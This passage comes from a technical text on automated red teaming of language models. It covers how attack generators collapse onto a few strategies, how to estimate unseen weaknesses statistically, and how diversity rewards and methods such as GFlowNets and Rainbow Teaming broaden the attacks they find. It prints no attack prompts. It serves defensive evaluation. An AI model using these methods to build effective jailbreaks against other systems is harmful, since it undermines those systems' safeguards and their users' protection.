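Since low entropy is part of the problem, an obvious remedy is to reward the generator for higher entropy. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, tried this with a 14-billion-parameter generator and GPT-4.1 as the target. They added a bonus for next-token entropy in the first five tokens of each attack, where they expected the generator to settle on a strategy. They also tried a method that rebalances updates to keep entropy stable. After 200 training steps, each generator wrote eight attacks per test request:

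| Measure | No entropy control | Entropy bonus | Rebalanced updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy (nats) | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Overlap in wording (Self-BLEU, lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Embedding distance (higher is more varied) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |

The bonus raised token entropy by more than half, but embedding distance rose only slightly and the success rate fell by 10 percentage points. Bullwinkel and colleagues read samples of the attacks and found more varied wording but still a narrow set of strategies, though they didn't count the strategies. Increasing the bonus by half made the output incoherent.

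The generator's narrow range of attacks may also have affected the target in the main experiments, where the target trained against the generator. The target's rate of harmful responses fell from 23.7% to 1.7% on one safety benchmark, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on a collection of attacks written by internet users. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the target had learned to resist the few strategies it saw in training.

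Raising the generator's temperature has similar limits. It can help if the generator still occasionally uses more than one strategy. Suppose it uses three strategies with probabilities 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005. If temperature applied to whole strategies, $T = 2$ would change these to 0.84, 0.10 and 0.06, and the chance that 50 attacks include the rarest strategy would rise from 22% to 95%. But temperature applies to individual tokens, so much of the added variety is in wording, and some attacks stop making sense.

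Hong and colleagues trained a small generator at temperatures up to 2.0. Raising the temperature made its attacks more diverse, but not as diverse as those of a generator trained at 0.7 with a reward for novelty. A higher temperature is still easy to try. The evaluator should count how many new strategies succeed, because garbled attacks also score as diverse on most automatic measures.

### How many independent attacks a test contains

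If 1,000 independent attacks all fail, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is 0.3%. But suppose the attacks form 20 clusters of 50 similar ones, and the correlation between results within a cluster is 0.8. The correction for related prompts given earlier then reduces the effective number of attacks to

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1000}{1 + (50-1) \times 0.8} \approx 25$$

The 95% upper limit is now $1 - 0.05^{1/25}$, or about 11%. More attacks of the same kinds don't help, but more kinds do:

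| Attacks, none successful | Effective number | Upper limit on harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 20 clusters of 50 | 25 | 11% |
| 20 clusters of 500 | 25 | 11% |
| 100 clusters of 10 | 122 | 2.4% |

The effective number is only a rule of thumb. If the clusters' success rates follow a beta distribution with the same correlation, an exact calculation for 20 clusters of 50 gives a limit of about 7%. Both figures are far above 0.3%.

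The evaluator can't estimate the correlation from a test in which no attack worked, because every result is the same. The estimate has to come from a test in which some attacks worked, perhaps on an earlier version of the target. Without such a test, the cautious choice is to count each cluster as a single attack, which gives a limit of 14% for 20 clusters.

Collapsed generators usually produce uneven clusters, which makes the problem worse. If one cluster has 620 attacks and the other 19 have 20 each, the average cluster size in the formula, which has to be weighted by size, is 392, and the effective number falls to about 3. Keeping one attack per cluster would raise it to 20, but the limit would then apply to the average over strategies instead of the one over what the generator writes. The average over strategies is usually more useful to an evaluator interested in coverage.

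### Estimating how many strategies are still unseen

When a test finds successful attacks, the evaluator can group them by strategy and ask how many strategies the test missed. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate the number of species in a forest from the animals they catch. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applied their methods to software testing, treating the inputs that an automatic tester feeds to a program as the animals and the different behaviours they trigger as the species.

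Suppose an evaluator has 200 successful attacks that fall into 12 strategies. Three of the strategies appear once and two appear twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next success uses a new strategy is the number of strategies seen once, $f_1$, divided by the number of successes:

$$\frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{3}{200} = 1.5\%$$

To see why this works, suppose the generator produces one more success. Its strategy is new exactly when that strategy appears only once in the enlarged sample. If all the successes are independent draws from the same generator, the last one is as likely as any other to have a strategy that appears only once. The chance that its strategy is new therefore equals the expected share of successes in the enlarged sample whose strategy appears only once.

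The Chao1 estimate of the total number of strategies also uses $f_2$, the number seen twice:

$$S + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = 12 + \frac{3^2}{2 \times 2} \approx 14$$

Here $S$ is the number of strategies seen so far. Chao1 estimates a lower limit on the total number of strategies, because we can't tell from a sample how many extremely rare ones exist. Both estimates rest on very few observations. With only three strategies seen exactly once each, a rough 95% range for the chance of seeing a new one is 0.3% to 4.4%.

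The two estimates describe only what this generator tends to write, so the test can miss working strategies even when both estimates suggest that it is nearly complete. Suppose 40 strategies work against the target, but the generator uses 28 of them so rarely that together they account for 1 in 10,000 of its successes. A sample of 200 successes will contain none of the 28 about 98% of the time. Real users might still choose one of them in 30% of their successful attacks.

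The estimates can look more reassuring as the generator gets worse. In this hypothetical example, an evaluator collects 200 successes from the same generator at three points in its training:

| Stage | Strategies seen | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance that the next is new | Chao1 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 30 | 10 | 5 | 5.0% | 40 |
| Partly narrowed | 12 | 3 | 2 | 1.5% | 14 |
| Collapsed | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 4 |

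The target is the same in every row. An evaluator who saw only the last row would conclude that the target had four weaknesses and that the test had found them all.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz showed in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that the usual estimators can be badly overoptimistic for testing tools that learn from their own results, because the chance of finding a particular error changes during the test. That chance also changes while an attack generator is being trained, so the evaluator should stop training before collecting the sample for these estimates.

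A second source of attacks gives a better check. Suppose human testers find ten working strategies, and only three are among the generator's 12. The generator then found 30% of the testers' strategies. If it also found 30% of all working strategies, there are $12/0.3 = 40$ in total. This assumes that the two sources find strategies independently. In practice, both will probably find the obvious ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Even without this estimate, the seven strategies that the generator missed show that its 1.5% did not reflect the target's remaining weaknesses.

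### Rewarding the generator for variety

Several methods from 2024 changed the reward to keep attacks diverse. Hong and colleagues rewarded each attack for differing from all earlier ones in wording and embedding, and added an entropy bonus. Their attacks were more varied than those from ordinary reinforcement learning and succeeded at least as often. They used a generator with only 137 million parameters and relied on an automatic classifier to label toxicity. The method found 196 prompts that drew flagged responses from Llama 2 7B Chat, but several of the published examples look confused or condescending rather than dangerous.

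Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, separated the choice of goal from the choice of attack. A language model first wrote a large set of varied goals, each with its own test of success. The generator then made a series of attacks on each goal, with a reward for differing in style from its earlier attempts. To measure style, they removed the part of each embedding that reflected the goal. They tested the methods on GPT-4 Turbo, with three training runs for each method that involved training:

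| Method | Attack diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Reward for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Novelty reward | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Varied goals | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Varied goals and style reward | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The untrained generator produces by far the most diverse attacks, but almost none of them work. Diversity is therefore worth comparing only alongside success, and preferably among successful attacks. Results with the novelty reward also varied greatly between runs, and when Beutel and colleagues read the attacks it produced, they found them fairly uniform.

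The table overstates how well their own method covered the varied goals, because its success rate counts any response that a general safety classifier flagged. When they checked whether the response met the assigned goal, the rate was 15% with varied goals alone and 3% with the style reward added. The generator had mostly learned to trigger the classifier regardless of the assigned goal.

In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained their attack generator as a GFlowNet, a type of model that learns to produce each attack with a probability proportional to its reward. If two attacks have rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, a generator that maximises reward would always choose the first, while a GFlowNet would choose them 60% and 40% of the time. The reward depends on both how well an attack works and how natural its text is, and the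 balance between the two was hard to set. They therefore added a second stage, in which they retrained the original model on all the good attacks from the first stage, giving each the same weight.

Sampling in proportion to reward spreads probability over texts rather than over strategies. If one strategy has 1,000 possible wordings and another has ten, and every wording has the same reward, the first strategy gets 99% of the attacks.

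More recent work has improved on these methods. To learn the right proportions, a GFlowNet normally has to estimate the total reward of all possible attacks, which is difficult and can make training unstable. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, avoid this by comparing attacks in pairs. For attacks $y_1$ and $y_2$ with rewards $R$, training minimises

$$\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} - \ln\frac{R(y_1)}{R(y_2)}\right)^2$$

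where $\pi$ is the probability that the generator writes the attack. The total reward cancels out. The method also ignores pairs with nearly equal rewards, where the difference may be noise, and gives no reward to attacks that contain very unlikely text.

Kwon and colleagues compared the methods by drawing 1,024 attacks from each and grouping the successful ones by similarity:

| Method | Distinct clusters of successful attacks | Success rate |
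|---|---|---|
| Reward for success only (PPO) | 3 | 92% |
| PPO with novelty reward | 4 | 37% |
| GFlowNet | 18 | 94% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 33 | 66% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 75 | 7% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 134 | 93% |

PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and Jailbreak-R1 is a larger generator that other researchers had already trained on different targets. Stable-GFlowNet clearly finds the most clusters for a fixed number of attacks, but the number of clusters can't exceed the number of successes. Jailbreak-R1 had only about 75 successes, and nearly every one was in its own cluster. Stable-GFlowNet had about 950, with an average of seven per cluster. A fairer comparison of variety would draw the same number of successes from each method.

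The cluster counts also depend on how similar two attacks must be to share a cluster. The generator and target in the main test had only 1.5 billion parameters each. Further tests suggest that replacing the rule for natural text helped more than pairwise comparison did. That replacement alone raised the ordinary GFlowNet's cluster count from 14 to 67. Adding pairwise comparison raised it to 108, and ignoring small reward differences as well raised it to 121.

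In another experiment, Kwon and colleagues trained the target to refuse the attacks found by the ordinary GFlowNet. PPO's success rate then fell from 92% to 0.03%, but Stable-GFlowNet's fell only to 23%. A developer who retested the target with only the narrower PPO generator would have thought the problem was solved.

### Assigning areas in advance

Evaluators can also decide which areas the attacks should cover before generating any. Rainbow Teaming, a method from 2024, does this with a grid of attack styles and topics. It keeps the best attack found for each cell and uses a language model to write variations on the attacks already there. This approach, called quality-diversity search, prevents one successful strategy from replacing all the others, because each attack is compared only with others in its own cell. Evaluators can also see which cells are empty. However, as Kwon and colleagues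 point out, the attacks are limited to the styles and topics in the grid. A full grid is therefore evidence of coverage only if the grid includes the important kinds of attack.

In a simpler version, the evaluator assigns the generator one strategy at a time through its instructions. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest training with several sets of instructions but didn't test this. Beutel and colleagues found that their generator's attacks often didn't match the assigned goal, so the evaluator should check that the attacks follow the assigned strategy. Results should also be reported separately for each strategy. If 1,000 attacks cover 20 strategies equally and all fail, the upper limit on each strategy's success rate is 5.8%, provided the 50 attacks within it are independent. Near-copies among them would raise that limit.

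Using several generators helps if they produce different kinds of attacks. Training the same generator again with a new random seed may not be enough. In Tava's three earlier runs, the same broad family of strategies grew from 7–8% of attacks to between 41% and 74%. Generators built from different base models, or trained against different targets, are more likely to find different weaknesses.

Earlier checkpoints of a single generator are another source of varied attacks. In the run where Tava trained the target alongside the generator, diversity at iteration 8 was still slightly above its starting level, and 92% of requests already had a success within eight attempts. An evaluator who kept only the final checkpoint would have lost most of that variety for a small gain in best-of-8 success. This result comes from one run, but saving attacks throughout training takes little extra work.

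Human testers can bring knowledge that no generator has, but without direction they may return to familiar topics. In *STAR* (2024), Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues gave testers specific instructions, such as which rule to test and which group the harm should concern. They report better coverage than less structured red teaming, at no extra cost. Instructions can also send testers to areas where the generator found little. Some testers should still be free to choose their own approach, because assigned areas can cover only the kinds of failure that someone thought to list.
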